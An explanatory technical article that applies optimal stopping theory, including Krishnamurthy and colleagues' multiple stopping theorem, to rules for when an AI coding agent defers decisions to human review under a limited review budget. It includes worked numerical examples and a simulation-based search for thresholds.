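# Belief thresholds from multiple stopping problems as a rule for when an AI agent should defer to a human

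## The decision to hand over, and the terms needed to state it

A deferral rule specifies when an AI agent should hand a decision to a human instead of acting on its own judgment. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task one action at a time, using tools to run programs, edit files and send messages. One candidate rule comes from optimal stopping, the mathematics of choosing when to act on uncertain evidence. In some optimal stopping problems, the best policy is to track a probability and act once it crosses a fixed boundary.

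Suppose an agent is moving a company's billing code from one payment provider to another. It reads the existing code, edits a few dozen files, runs the tests, installs a library, and eventually prepares a script to rewrite customer records in the live database. At every step it can carry on, or it can defer and ask an engineer to look. The engineer then has to check both the code and the actions the agent takes while producing it, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out. Some effects of those actions, such as the script's changes to customer records, may never appear in the code.

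Coding agents already stop to ask users questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asks for approval before acting. Another 12% are requests for missing passwords or access, which have little to do with judgment. In the user sessions behind *SWE-chat* (2026), Claude Code asked for clarification in only 3.0 to 3.2% of turns. Users interrupted it somewhat more often than it asked, whereas in Anthropic's data it asked more often than users interrupted. Neither set of figures shows whether the agent asks when it should, and Anthropic warns that Claude "may not be stopping at the right moments".

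Deciding when an agent should defer requires a standard, and models do not share one. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models make a series of yes-or-no predictions, told them how accurate predictions of that kind tend to be, and let each model act on its answer or escalate to a human. GPT-5-mini began to prefer acting at an accuracy of about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so only at about 91%. A company that replaces one model with the other therefore changes its deferral policy without deciding to. This is a reason to look for a deferral rule that follows from stated assumptions about costs and probabilities rather than from a designer's preferences or a model's default behavior.

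### A threshold for a single decision

For one decision taken alone, such a rule exists, and the derivation is short. Let p be the probability that the agent's intended action is right. A wrong action costs c_w. A review, meaning one use of a human's attention on one decision, costs c_l (the l stands for labour), and c_l is smaller than c_w. Assume also that a right action costs nothing and that the reviewer always reaches the right answer. Acting then costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while deferring costs c_l for certain. Deferring is cheaper when

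c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

Suppose a bad change to the billing code costs $200 to repair and a review costs $50 of an engineer's time. The cost ratio is 4 and the threshold is 75%. If the agent is 80% likely to be right (p = 80%), acting costs $40 on average, which is less than the review. At 70%, acting costs $60 on average, so the agent should ask. The threshold rises with the cost ratio. If an error in the records script would cost a hundred times as much as a review, the agent should defer unless it is at least 99% likely to be right.

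The rule is much older than language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of classifiers that may decline to answer back to 1970, when Chow and Hellman each wrote on it. In Chow's version, as stated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020), a wrong label incurs a loss of 1, declining incurs a loss of c, and the classifier declines whenever the most probable label has probability 1 − c or less. The paper also points out that applying the rule requires only knowing whether that probability exceeds 1 − c. If c is 0.2, for example, the classifier should answer at both 0.88 and 0.96.

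*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a software assistant. LookOut read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar. The expected value of each option is a linear function of that probability, and the best option is the one with the highest expected value. As the probability rises, the best option typically changes twice, so LookOut had two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the upper one. The probability needed before acting depends on the user's situation. For example, it is higher when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted calendar window then does more harm.

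### Calibration and discrimination

The decision depends on p, but an agent has only an estimate of it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that 1 − c_l/c_w is the unique best threshold, assuming the estimate equals the true probability. The practical version of that assumption is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A calibrated agent is right on about 80% of the decisions to which it assigns a probability of 80%. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well a score ranks the cases that fail above the cases that succeed, whatever the score's numerical values.

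An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, and the reverse. Suppose two agents each make 100 decisions and get 80 right. Agent A states 80% confidence in every decision, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Agent B states 99% confidence in the 80 decisions that turn out right and 90% in the 20 that turn out wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, because it is less confident in every wrong decision than in any right one, but its calibration is bad, because none of the decisions it gave 90% were right.

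With the threshold at 75%, neither agent ever defers, and each makes 20 errors, which cost $200 each and $4,000 in total. Someone who has seen agent B's record can fix this by raising its threshold to 95%. Agent B then defers exactly the 20 bad decisions, which costs $1,000 in reviews. No threshold helps agent A, because it can only defer everything, which costs $5,000, or defer nothing.

Calibration requires more than an average confidence that matches average accuracy. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

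### Why one decision at a time is not enough

The billing agent faces hundreds of decisions, and the engineer will not look at hundreds of requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the supply of human judgment is finite and does not grow just because a fleet of agents can produce more patches. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on its simplest category of task and 67% on highly complex ones. It suggests this is likely in part because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

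A limit of this kind is a review budget, which is the largest number of reviews the agent may still request, written L at the start of the task. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a rule for using the budget when all the decisions are available at once: calculate the expected saving from reviewing each decision, then review those with the largest positive savings, up to the budget. An agent in the middle of a task cannot do this, because most of its decisions do not exist yet.

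Suppose the billing agent has one review left and two decisions to make, at the same $200 and $50. For the present decision, p is 70%, so under the one-shot rule the agent should defer, for an expected saving of $60 − $50 = $10. The last decision is equally likely to be easy (p = 95%) or hard (p = 40%). A review would save $120 − $50 = $70 if it is hard and would not be worth using if it is easy. Keeping the review for the last decision is therefore worth half of $70, or $35, so the agent should make the present decision itself. It should use the review now only if that saves more than $35, which happens when p is below 57.5%. If the agent had a second review, the threshold would return to 75%, because using one now would still leave one for the last decision. The right threshold depends on how many reviews remain and on what is likely to come later, and the one-shot formula includes neither.

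The agent may also be able to gather more evidence before deciding. Suppose p is 70% again, reviews are not scarce, and the agent can run one more test, which is equally likely to raise p to 90% or lower it to 50%. Acting at once costs $60 on average, and deferring at once costs $50. If the agent tests first, it will act at an average cost of $20 if p rises and defer at a cost of $50 if p falls, for an average of $35 plus the price of the test. Testing first is therefore the best option if the test costs less than $15, but the one-shot comparison leaves it out.

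### Hidden states and beliefs

A model of the whole sequence needs something to connect one step to the next, usually a hidden state. This is a variable that the agent cannot observe directly and that determines whether a review is worthwhile. In the simplest version, it has two values, on track and off track. The agent's work might go off track because it misread the old billing rules and every later edit builds on that mistake. The state can change from step to step. If the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one, the sequence of states is a Markov chain. For the billing agent, we assume that work that is on track has a 4% probability of going off track at each step, and that work that is off track stays that way.

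The agent sees a series of noisy observations, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state but do not reveal it. Suppose the test suite fails 60% of the time when the work is off track and, because some tests are flaky, 20% of the time when it is on track.

From these ingredients the agent can compute a belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. With two states, a single number is enough. The agent updates the belief using Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose the belief that the work is off track is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the tests fail. Failure is three times as likely when the work is off track (60%) as when it is on track (20%), so the odds become 3 to 9 and the belief rises to 25%. Before the next signal, there is a 4% chance that work on track has gone off track, so the belief becomes 25% plus 4% of the remaining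 75%, or 28%. If the tests fail again, odds of 28 to 72 become 84 to 72, and the belief rises to 54%. If they pass instead, which is half as likely off track as on track, the belief falls to 16%.

For any number of states the same two steps, movement and then evidence, fit in one line:

new belief in state j ∝ B(j, y) × Σ_i π(i) P(i, j)

Here π(i) is the old belief in state i, P(i, j) is the probability of moving from i to j, and B(j, y) is the probability of observing y in state j. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

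Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search old records for it or ask a person. The hidden state is whether the records contain the answer, and it never changes. If there is a 60% chance that they do, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the answer if it is there, the first search succeeds with probability 30%. That probability falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. Wang and colleagues prove that once such an agent has run out of other work, two cutoffs on the number of failed searches determine its best choice between searching and asking. They also show that an agent with other work left can do better by asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for the reply, so when to ask depends on more than the agent's uncertainty.

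A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) adds actions and their costs to the hidden chain and its signals. It models repeated decisions about a hidden state seen through noisy signals. The record of past signals and actions grows at every step, but *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) explains that a decision maker can keep only the current belief and still decide equally well. A policy is then a map from beliefs to actions. The best policy assigns each belief the action that minimizes the immediate cost plus the expected future cost. Computing this map exactly is feasible only for small problems, because it must cover a continuum of beliefs.

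Under a threshold rule, the agent acts when its belief is on one side of a fixed boundary. If the best policy provably has this form and there are only two hidden states, finding it means searching for one number instead of a whole map from beliefs to actions.

### Stopping problems and where they come from

The POMDPs for which such proofs exist are mostly stopping problems, in which the decision maker chooses at each moment whether to continue or stop. One example from statistics is sequential testing, where observations come in one at a time and the experimenter must decide when there are enough to accept or reject a hypothesis. Another is machine replacement, where an operator decides when to buy a new factory machine, using the quality of the current machine's products as indirect evidence of whether it may have deteriorated.

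Quickest change detection is the closest of the classical cases to the billing agent. A process runs normally until, at some random moment, it changes for good. The observer sees only noisy measurements and incurs a penalty for each step of delay after the change, or for raising the alarm too early. Krishnamurthy shows that the best policy is a single threshold on the probability that the change has happened. Suppose stopping is best at two different beliefs. Any belief between them is a weighted mixture of the two, and the expected penalty for stopping there is the same mixture of their stopping penalties. No policy can do better, because even an observer who learned which of the two original beliefs applied would do no better than to stop. The beliefs at which stopping is best therefore form an unbroken interval. The interval includes certainty that the change has happened, since waiting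 longer would only add delay, and its lower boundary is the threshold.

An alarm of this kind goes off only once, but the billing agent may ask for several reviews and has to keep working after each. Its task is therefore a multiple stopping problem, in which an agent chooses at most L moments to take a rewarded action while a hidden state evolves. *Multiple Stopping Time POMDPs* (Krishnamurthy, Aprem and Bhatt, 2017) proves that threshold rules are also optimal for such problems under certain conditions. Its motivating example is a broadcaster on the live-streaming service Periscope who wants to show up to L advertisements during a session, when viewers are most interested. The viewers' interest is the hidden state, and their comments and likes are noisy signals of it.

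Applying the theorem to deferral is so far an analogy, with reviews in place of advertisements and failing tests in place of likes. The theorem requires that the reward for each stop depend on the hidden state at that moment, and that the probabilities of how the state changes and how it produces signals be fixed. Viewers' interest in a live stream may meet these conditions well enough, but someone still needs to check whether an engineer's review of an agent's work does.

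## The multiple stopping problem and why its solution is a set of thresholds

The theorem of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in *Automatica* in 2018, gives a separate threshold for each number of stops left. It also shows that the decision maker should be choosier when fewer stops remain. This second result requires much weaker assumptions than the first, which matters when applying the theorem to problems other than advertising.

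### The model

The hidden state takes a value from 1 to S, with movement probabilities P(i, j) and signal probabilities B(i, y) as before. At each step the decision maker either stops and receives a reward r(i), where i is the current state, or continues and receives no reward. It can stop at most L times. A discount factor ρ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at ρ = 0.8 a reward loses a fifth of its value with each step.

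The word "stop" is slightly misleading because the chain continues afterward just as it would have without the stop. The only change is that the number of stops left falls from l to l − 1. For the billing agent, a stop is a review, L is the review budget, and r(i) is the net benefit of a review in state i. The model therefore assumes that a review does not change the hidden state, which is a strong assumption because reviews are meant to put work back on track. The model also takes L as given. The preprint calls L a design parameter but does not address how large it should be.

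The best action depends only on the current belief π and on l. Write V(π, l) for the largest expected total reward from here on, r·π for the expected reward of stopping now (the sum of r(i)π(i) over all states), and π′ for the belief after the next movement and observation. The two options are then worth:

stop: r·π + ρ E[V(π′, l − 1)]

continue: ρ E[V(π′, l)]

E is the average over the possible next observations, weighted by their probabilities given π. V(π, l) is the larger of the two values, and V(π, 0) is zero. These are the problem's Bellman equations, which express the value of a decision now in terms of the value of the best decisions later. *The Partially Observed Markovian Optimal Stopping Problem*, a note on work by Hammar and Stadler, gives a more general pair of equations in which the rewards and how the state changes can depend on the number of stops left.

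Subtracting one line from the other gives a simpler rule. Stopping is best when

r·π ≥ ρ E[W(π′, l)], where W(π, l) = V(π, l) − V(π, l − 1).

W(π, l) is the value of having l stops instead of l − 1. The decision maker should use a stop when the reward for using it now is at least the value of keeping it for later. The billing agent in the earlier example made the same comparison when it had one review for two decisions.

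The stopping set for l is the set of beliefs that satisfy this inequality. In general, the Bellman equations allow this set to consist of several separate pieces.

### A case with two dates

A small enough case can be solved by hand. Suppose the billing agent can ask for a review on only two dates. A review is worth 8 if the agent is off track and −2 if it is not, as it would be if each review subtracts 2 and catching an off-track agent adds 10. At each step, an on-track agent goes off track with probability 0.1 and an off-track agent stays off track, and ρ is 0.8. Before the second date, a warning appears with probability 0.8 if the agent is off track and 0.2 if it is on track.

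Let b be the belief that the agent is off track. A review now is worth 8b − 2(1 − b) = 10b − 2, which is positive when b is above 0.20. At the second date there is nothing to save a review for, so an agent with any reviews left should use one if b is at least 0.20. The same threshold applies at the first date if the agent has two reviews, because using one still leaves one for the second date.

An agent with one review compares 10b − 2, the expected reward from reviewing now, with the value of waiting. By the second date, before the agent knows whether a warning has appeared, its belief that it is off track rises to m = 0.1 + 0.9b. The probability that the agent is off track and sees a warning is 0.8m, and the probability that it is on track and sees one is 0.2(1 − m). Reviewing after a warning therefore adds 8 × 0.8m − 2 × 0.2(1 − m) = 6.8m − 0.4 to the expected reward. Reviewing without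 a warning adds 8 × 0.2m − 2 × 0.8(1 − m) = 3.2m − 1.6, which is positive only if m is above 0.5, or b above about 0.444.

Below b = 0.444, the agent that waits will review only after a warning, so waiting is worth 0.8 × (6.8m − 0.4) = 0.224 + 4.896b. This equals 10b − 2 at b = 2.224/5.104, or about 0.436. Above 0.444, the agent that waits will use its review at the second date whatever it sees, so waiting is worth 7.2b − 0.8, which is always less than 10b − 2 in that range. The only threshold is therefore at about 0.436.

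At b = 0.30, a review now is worth 1. If the agent waits, there is a 42% chance of a warning, which would raise the belief to 0.70 and make a review worth about 5. After discounting, waiting is worth 1.69, so an agent with one review should keep it. An agent with two should use one now. If it waited for its belief to reach the threshold of 0.436, it would give up a reward of 1 and get nothing in return.

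Waiting to use a review can be worthwhile for two reasons: the agent may go off track in the meantime, which would make the review more useful, and the warning may show whether it has. With one review, the threshold is 0.436. It would be 0.20 without either effect, 0.368 if the agent never went off track between the dates, and 0.429 if it did but the warnings carried no information. Most of the rise from 0.20 therefore comes from the drift. The warning adds little to it because, for a belief near 0.43, the absence of a warning leaves the belief just under 0.20, where a review makes almost no difference. A perfect warning would raise the threshold to 0.623.

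In this example, delay reduces the reward only through the discount ρ. At ρ = 1, an agent with one review would never do worse by waiting, because if it is off track now, it will still be off track at the second date, and a review will still be worth 8. In practice, an off-track agent may do damage every hour, and whoever sets up the model has to include that damage in ρ or in the rewards.

With a third date, and a warning before it like the one before the second, the same calculation gives these thresholds:

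| Dates left, including this one | One review left | Two reviews left | Three reviews left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.436 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.542 | 0.370 | 0.20 |

The threshold is higher when fewer reviews remain and when more dates remain. It is 0.20, the one-shot value, whenever there are at least as many reviews as dates left.

### Comparing beliefs about more than two states

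With two states, a belief is a single number, so it is clear when one belief is higher than another. With three states, beliefs are points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state, and a threshold makes sense only after we define when one point is higher than another.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the monotone likelihood ratio order to compare beliefs. The states are numbered so that state 1 has the highest reward. One belief is higher than another if the ratio of its probability to the other's never rises from one state to the next. For example, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) is higher than (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), because the ratios are 2, 1.67 and 0.2. The order is only partial, so some beliefs can't be ranked against each other. The beliefs (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) have ratios of 1.33, 2.5 and 0.2, which rise and then fall, so neither is higher.

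This order is useful because Bayes' rule preserves it. An observation multiplies the probability of each state by the same likelihood in both beliefs. The likelihoods therefore cancel in the ratios, which change only by a common factor, so the higher belief stays higher.

A more familiar order, first-order stochastic dominance, lacks this property. It ranks one belief above another if the first gives at least as much probability to state 1, at least as much to states 1 and 2 together, and so on. In an example from Krishnamurthy, state 1 is the best state, and the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) ranks above (0, 2/3, 1/3). Suppose an observation rules out state 1 and is equally likely in the other two states. The beliefs become (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (0, 2/3, 1/3), and the ranking has reversed. Under this order, two decision makers who see the same evidence can swap ranks, so any argument that needs the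 higher belief to stay higher over time would fail.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem puts one condition each on the movement of the state, the signals and the rewards. The conditions on movement and signals use the same property of a matrix. A matrix A is totally positive of order 2 if, for every pair of rows i < k and every pair of columns j < m,

A(i, j) A(k, m) ≥ A(i, m) A(k, j).

The transition matrix P must be totally positive of order 2, so that a higher belief about today's state gives a higher belief about tomorrow's. With two states, the condition reduces to P(1, 1) ≥ P(2, 1), which means an agent that is off track is at least as likely to be off track at the next step as one that is on track. In the two-date case, these probabilities are 1 and 0.1. A chain that swaps states 1 and 2 at every step fails the condition, because a high probability of state 1 today means a high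 probability of state 2 tomorrow.

**Signals.** B must be totally positive of order 2, which means the observations can be ordered so that earlier ones always favor lower-numbered states. In the two-date case, a warning is first in this order and no warning is second. Many standard distributions meet the condition, including the Poisson, the binomial, and the normal with a fixed variance, provided their parameters change in one direction as the state number rises.

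**Rewards.** The vector (I − ρP)r must have decreasing entries, where I is the identity matrix. Entry i of this vector is

r(i) − ρ Σ_j P(i, j) r(j),

which is what a stop pays now in state i minus the discounted amount that it would pay, on average, one step later. It is the premium for stopping now instead of at the next step. The premium must be highest in state 1 and must never rise from one state to the next.

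Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that if the condition on movement also holds, this condition implies that r itself is decreasing. With two states the converse also holds, so an agent meets the condition if reviews are worth more when it is off track than when it is on track. In the two-date case the premiums are 1.6 and −1.2.

With three or more states, a decreasing r is not enough. Suppose state 1 has a reward of 10 and a 90% chance of lasting another step, and otherwise turns into state 2. State 2 has a reward of 9 but a 90% chance of turning into state 3, which has no reward and is permanent. At ρ = 0.9, the premium for stopping now is only 1.09 in state 1, where the opportunity will probably still be there at the next step, and 8.19 in state 2, where it probably will not. In a deferral problem, state 1 could be a serious error that an engineer can fix at any time, and state 2 a slightly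 smaller one that is about to become irreversible. The theorem gives no guarantee for such a problem, because it requires the most rewarding state also to be the most urgent. When the chain moves very slowly and ρ is below 1, a strictly decreasing r is enough, because the most rewarding state is then also the most urgent.

The first numerical example in the *Automatica* paper has three states. The rows of P are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and (0, 0.1, 0.9). There is one inequality for each combination of a pair of rows and a pair of columns, which makes nine, and all nine hold. The smallest margin is 0.01, as in 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.01.

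The observations in this example are Poisson counts with means of 12, 7 and 2 in states 1, 2 and 3. According to the paper, B meets the condition because the means fall as the state number rises. With the counts in their usual order, the means would have to rise with the state number, as they do in Krishnamurthy's earlier tutorial. For states 1 and 2 and counts of 0 and 1, the difference between the two sides of the inequality has the sign of 7 − 12, so the condition fails. Listing the counts from high to low fixes this, because the high counts, which favor state 1, then come first. The results stay the same because Bayes' rule gives the same beliefs whatever order the observations are listed in.

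The rewards are 9, 3 and 1. Stopping one step later would give an average reward of 2.8, 2.0 or 1.2, depending on the present state, so the premiums are 9 − 2.8ρ, 3 − 2ρ and 1 − 1.2ρ. They decrease in that order for every ρ between 0 and 1, even at ρ = 1, where they are 6.2, 1.0 and −0.2. The example therefore meets all the conditions.

### The theorem

Even with the likelihood ratio order, many pairs of beliefs cannot be compared. Krishnamurthy and colleagues get around this by looking at certain straight lines through the set of beliefs. One kind of line joins the corner where state 1 is certain to a belief that gives state 1 no probability. Along this line the probability of state 1 changes, while the other states keep the same proportions to one another, so any two beliefs on the line are comparable. For example, if the first belief gives state 1 a probability of 0.6 and the second gives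 it 0.3, the ratio of the first to the second is 2 for state 1 and about 0.57 for every other state. Lines from the corner for state S work the same way. Lines from the corners for the states in between do not, because the one ratio that differs from the rest then falls in the middle of the list.

Under the three conditions, Theorem 1 states that some optimal policy has the following properties:

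- For each l, the best action changes at most once along any line toward certainty of state 1, and it changes from continuing to stopping. Toward certainty of state S it also changes at most once, from stopping to continuing.
- For each l, the switching points on these lines join up into a curve. The curve divides the beliefs into one connected region where stopping is best and one where continuing is best.
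- The stopping set with l − 1 stops left lies inside the stopping set with l stops left.

The last property, called nesting, means that a decision maker with fewer stops left needs a better opportunity before using one. In the two-date case, the agent with one review asks at beliefs from 0.436 to 1, which is within the range where the agent with two reviews asks, from 0.20 to 1.

The switching curves need not be straight. A stopping region is a finite union of convex sets and may not be convex itself, and a policy with straight boundaries is in general only an approximation. With two states, however, each curve is a single point, so the billing agent's policy is a list of L thresholds. To apply it, the agent needs only its current belief and the number of reviews left. The theorem does not give the thresholds, and for longer problems one has to estimate them by simulation.

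Nakai had already proved part of this result. *The problem of optimal stopping in a partially observable Markov chain* (Nakai, 1985) studies a decision maker who may stop a fixed number of times within a fixed number of periods, and proves that the stopping regions are nested. Nakai's later paper in Japanese, *尤度比を用いた順序と多段決定問題について* (中井, 1992), uses the likelihood ratio order to make the argument. There, the decision maker sees an offer each period and takes it or lets it pass, so the stopping regions are sets of offers, not beliefs. The regions also shrink when more periods remain, as in the columns of the table above. Each additional stop adds less to the total reward than the one before.

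Krishnamurthy and colleagues add the switching curves, a version with no fixed end date, and an algorithm that uses the shape of the solution. In their first example, each additional stop adds less value than the one before. If the decision maker starts out believing the three states are equally likely, a second stop adds 66% of what a single stop would earn, a third adds 45%, a fourth 34% and a fifth 29%.

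### Why the proof works

For a single stop, the mixture argument given earlier for change detection is enough. The reward for stopping is a straight line when plotted against the belief. The value of continuing is a convex curve, one that sags between any two of its points, because better information can only help. The line therefore lies above the curve on a single interval of beliefs.

With several stops, the line r·π has to lie above ρ E[W(π′, l)] instead, and W is the difference between two convex functions. Such a difference can curve upward in some places and downward in others, so the line could cross it many times. The mixture argument fails because better information now makes continuing more valuable and also makes stopping more valuable, since the decision maker still has other stops to place later.

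Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore prove instead that the advantage of continuing over stopping falls as the belief rises in the likelihood ratio order. Once the advantage is negative, it cannot become positive again further up the same line, so the best choice switches from continuing to stopping at most once along that line. They prove this by induction on the number of dates left, and a slightly simplified version of the proof follows.

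Let K(π, l) = ρ E[W(π′, l)] be the value of keeping a stop when l are left. Suppose that, with one date fewer to go, an additional stop is worth less to a decision maker who already has more of them, so that K(π, l) ≤ K(π, l − 1). There are three possibilities:

- If r·π is below K(π, l), it is best to continue with either l or l − 1 stops, and W(π, l) = K(π, l).
- If r·π lies between K(π, l) and K(π, l − 1), it is best to stop with l stops and continue with l − 1, and W(π, l) = r·π.
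- If r·π is at least K(π, l − 1), it is best to stop with either number, and W(π, l) = K(π, l − 1).

In every case W(π, l) is the middle one of the three numbers r·π, K(π, l) and K(π, l − 1). (For l = 1, treat K(π, 0) as infinite.)

Nesting follows at once. W(π, l) is never above K(π, l − 1), and by the same reasoning W(π, l − 1) is never below it. An additional stop is therefore still worth less to a decision maker who has more of them, and the induction continues. Since the value of keeping a stop is lower when more are left, any belief good enough for stopping with l − 1 stops is good enough with l. (The printed proof calls the differences W(π, l) − W(π, l − 1) non-negative, but its own argument makes them zero or negative.)

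To get thresholds, subtract r·π from everything. W(π, l) − r·π is the middle one of 0, K(π, l) − r·π and K(π, l − 1) − r·π. If the last two fall as the belief rises, so does the middle value. Each of them splits into two parts:

K(π, l) − r·π = ρ E[W(π′, l) − r·π′] − [(I − ρP)r]·π.

The part with the expectation falls as π rises, because W − r·π falls when there is one date fewer, and the conditions on movement and signals ensure that a higher belief today leads to higher beliefs tomorrow. The remaining part, minus the expected premium for stopping now, also falls because the premium is highest in the low-numbered states. This step needs the condition on rewards. The induction starts with no dates left, when W is zero and −r·π falls as the belief rises.

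The problem with no end date is the limit of problems with a fixed end as more dates are added. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note in the preprint that the results also hold at each date of a problem with a fixed end, although the thresholds then change from date to date.

### Where thresholds and nesting fail

Krishnamurthy and colleagues test their assumptions by changing the rewards in the three-state example while keeping P and B fixed. They then compute the best policy numerically on a grid of beliefs.

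In the second example, the rewards in the three states are 1, 2 and 1. The premiums for stopping now are 1 − 1.1ρ, 2 − 1.1ρ and 1 − 1.1ρ, which rise and then fall, and the policy is no longer monotone. A patient decision maker should stop when state 2 is certain, because no later stop can bring a higher reward, but should wait when state 1 is certain, because a better chance will come. Moving the belief toward state 1 can therefore take it out of the stopping set. The stopping sets are still nested.

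In the third example, the decision maker has two stops with different rewards. The first stop gives rewards of 3, 9 and 1 in the three states, and the last gives 9, 3 and 1. The policy is not monotone, and the stopping sets are not nested. A belief that suits the last stop can be bad for the first. An agent would face this problem if its first review went to a database specialist and its second to a security specialist.

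The paper presents both examples as violations of the condition on rewards, but the proof suggests that nesting fails for a different reason. The argument for nesting uses none of the three conditions and needs only that every stop have the same rewards, which is true in the second example and false in the third. To confirm this, suppose the last review is worth 1 whether or not the agent is off track, while the one before it is worth 8 or −2 as before. Each set of rewards meets the condition on its own. With one review left, the agent should use it immediately at any belief, because waiting only discounts it. With two left and the agent certainly on track, it should wait, because a review now would lose 2 and gain at most 0.8 at the next step. The preprint's remark that the results carry over to rewards that depend on l therefore cannot hold for nesting without a further restriction.

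For deferral, this makes the nesting result more robust than the threshold result. If every review has the same payoffs and does not change the hidden state, an agent should become more selective about when to defer as it has fewer reviews left, regardless of how its work goes off track or what signals it gets. The existence of a single threshold for each remaining review requires much stronger assumptions.

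The threshold structure also depends on what else the agent can do. In this model, observations are free and the agent chooses only whether to stop. The billing agent could also pay to run another test, as in an earlier example. *Optimal Stopping in a Partially Observable Markov Process with Costly Information* (Monahan, 1980) combines a single stop with the option of buying information and gives an example in which the best action does not follow a threshold. One reason a threshold can fail is that a test is most useful at beliefs where the right decision is in doubt, so the best action can change more than once as the belief rises.

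## Finding the thresholds by simulation

To find the thresholds that the theorem does not specify, Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulate the problem many times and adjust the thresholds after each pair of simulations.

### Why exact solution is out of reach

With a fixed number of dates and a finite set of possible observations, the value of the best policy at each belief is the height of the highest of a finite number of planes. Each plane gives the value of one plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. An exact algorithm starts at the last date and works backward, computing the whole set of planes at each step. Krishnamurthy explains that if one date has n planes, the date before it can have U × n^Y, where U is the number of actions and Y the number of possible observations. With two actions and two observations, one plane can become 2, then 8, 128, 32,768 and, after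 five steps, more than 2 billion. Algorithms can discard any plane that is never the highest, but in the worst case there are none to discard.

A grid of beliefs works for small problems such as the three-state examples, but it grows quickly with the number of states. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, the grid has 66 beliefs for three states and 131 million for 25 states.

### Straight boundaries

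Under the theorem's conditions, the search only has to find L switching curves, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues approximate each one with a straight boundary. With l stops left, the decision maker stops when

π(2) + θ_l(1) π(3) + … + θ_l(S − 2) π(S) ≤ θ_l(S − 1).

The left side is a score that is zero when state 1, the most rewarding state, is certain. The probability of state 2 has a weight of 1, the other probabilities have adjustable weights, and the last parameter is the cutoff. Each boundary has S − 1 parameters, so five boundaries for 25 states have 120 parameters in total. With two states, the rule is a single threshold on the belief, and the straight boundary is exact.

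Many values of these parameters would give a policy that lacks the properties in the theorem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore restrict the search with two sets of constraints:

- To keep the policy monotone, no weight and no cutoff may be negative, and state S must have the largest weight. Moving the belief toward state 1 then never raises the score, and moving it toward state S never lowers it.
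- To keep the stopping sets nested, no weight may fall and the cutoff may not rise when the number of stops left goes from l to l − 1.

For example, suppose there are three states, and the decision maker stops when π(2) + 1.5π(3) ≤ 0.6 with two stops left and when π(2) + 2π(3) ≤ 0.4 with one left. At the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the score is 0.5 with two stops left, so the decision maker stops. With one left, the score is 0.6, so the decision maker waits.

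The first set of constraints is necessary and sufficient for a monotone score, but a policy can be monotone without meeting it. For example, with weights of 0, 1 and 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.4, the best action changes at most once along each of the theorem's lines, yet the constraints exclude this policy because the last weight is below 1. The search can therefore leave out monotone policies with a straight boundary, although the paper describes the constraints as necessary as well as sufficient. The nesting constraints are sufficient but not necessary. An earlier version of the work, *Opportunistic Advertisement Scheduling in Live Social Media* (Krishnamurthy, Aprem and Bhatt, 2016), was stricter and required the same cutoff for every number of stops left.

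### One iteration of the search

No simple formula gives a policy's expected total reward as a function of its parameters, but a simulation can estimate it. The program draws hidden states and observations from P and B, updates the belief, applies the policy and adds up the discounted rewards. Improving parameters step by step from noisy estimates like these is called stochastic approximation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a version called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which repeats four steps:

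1. Choose +1 or −1 at random for each parameter. This list of signs, ω, is the direction.
2. Simulate the problem with the parameters moved by +cω, and again with them moved by −cω, where c is the size of the perturbation. Call the two total rewards J₊ and J₋.
3. Estimate the slope for each parameter as (J₊ − J₋)/(2c), multiplied by that parameter's sign in ω.
4. Add a times the estimated slope to each parameter, then reduce a and c for the next iteration.

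The method needs two simulations per iteration however many parameters there are. Changing 120 parameters one at a time would take 240. But the method's estimate of each parameter's effect is crude, because it also includes the effects of all the others. Those effects cancel out on average, since the signs of the changes are random.

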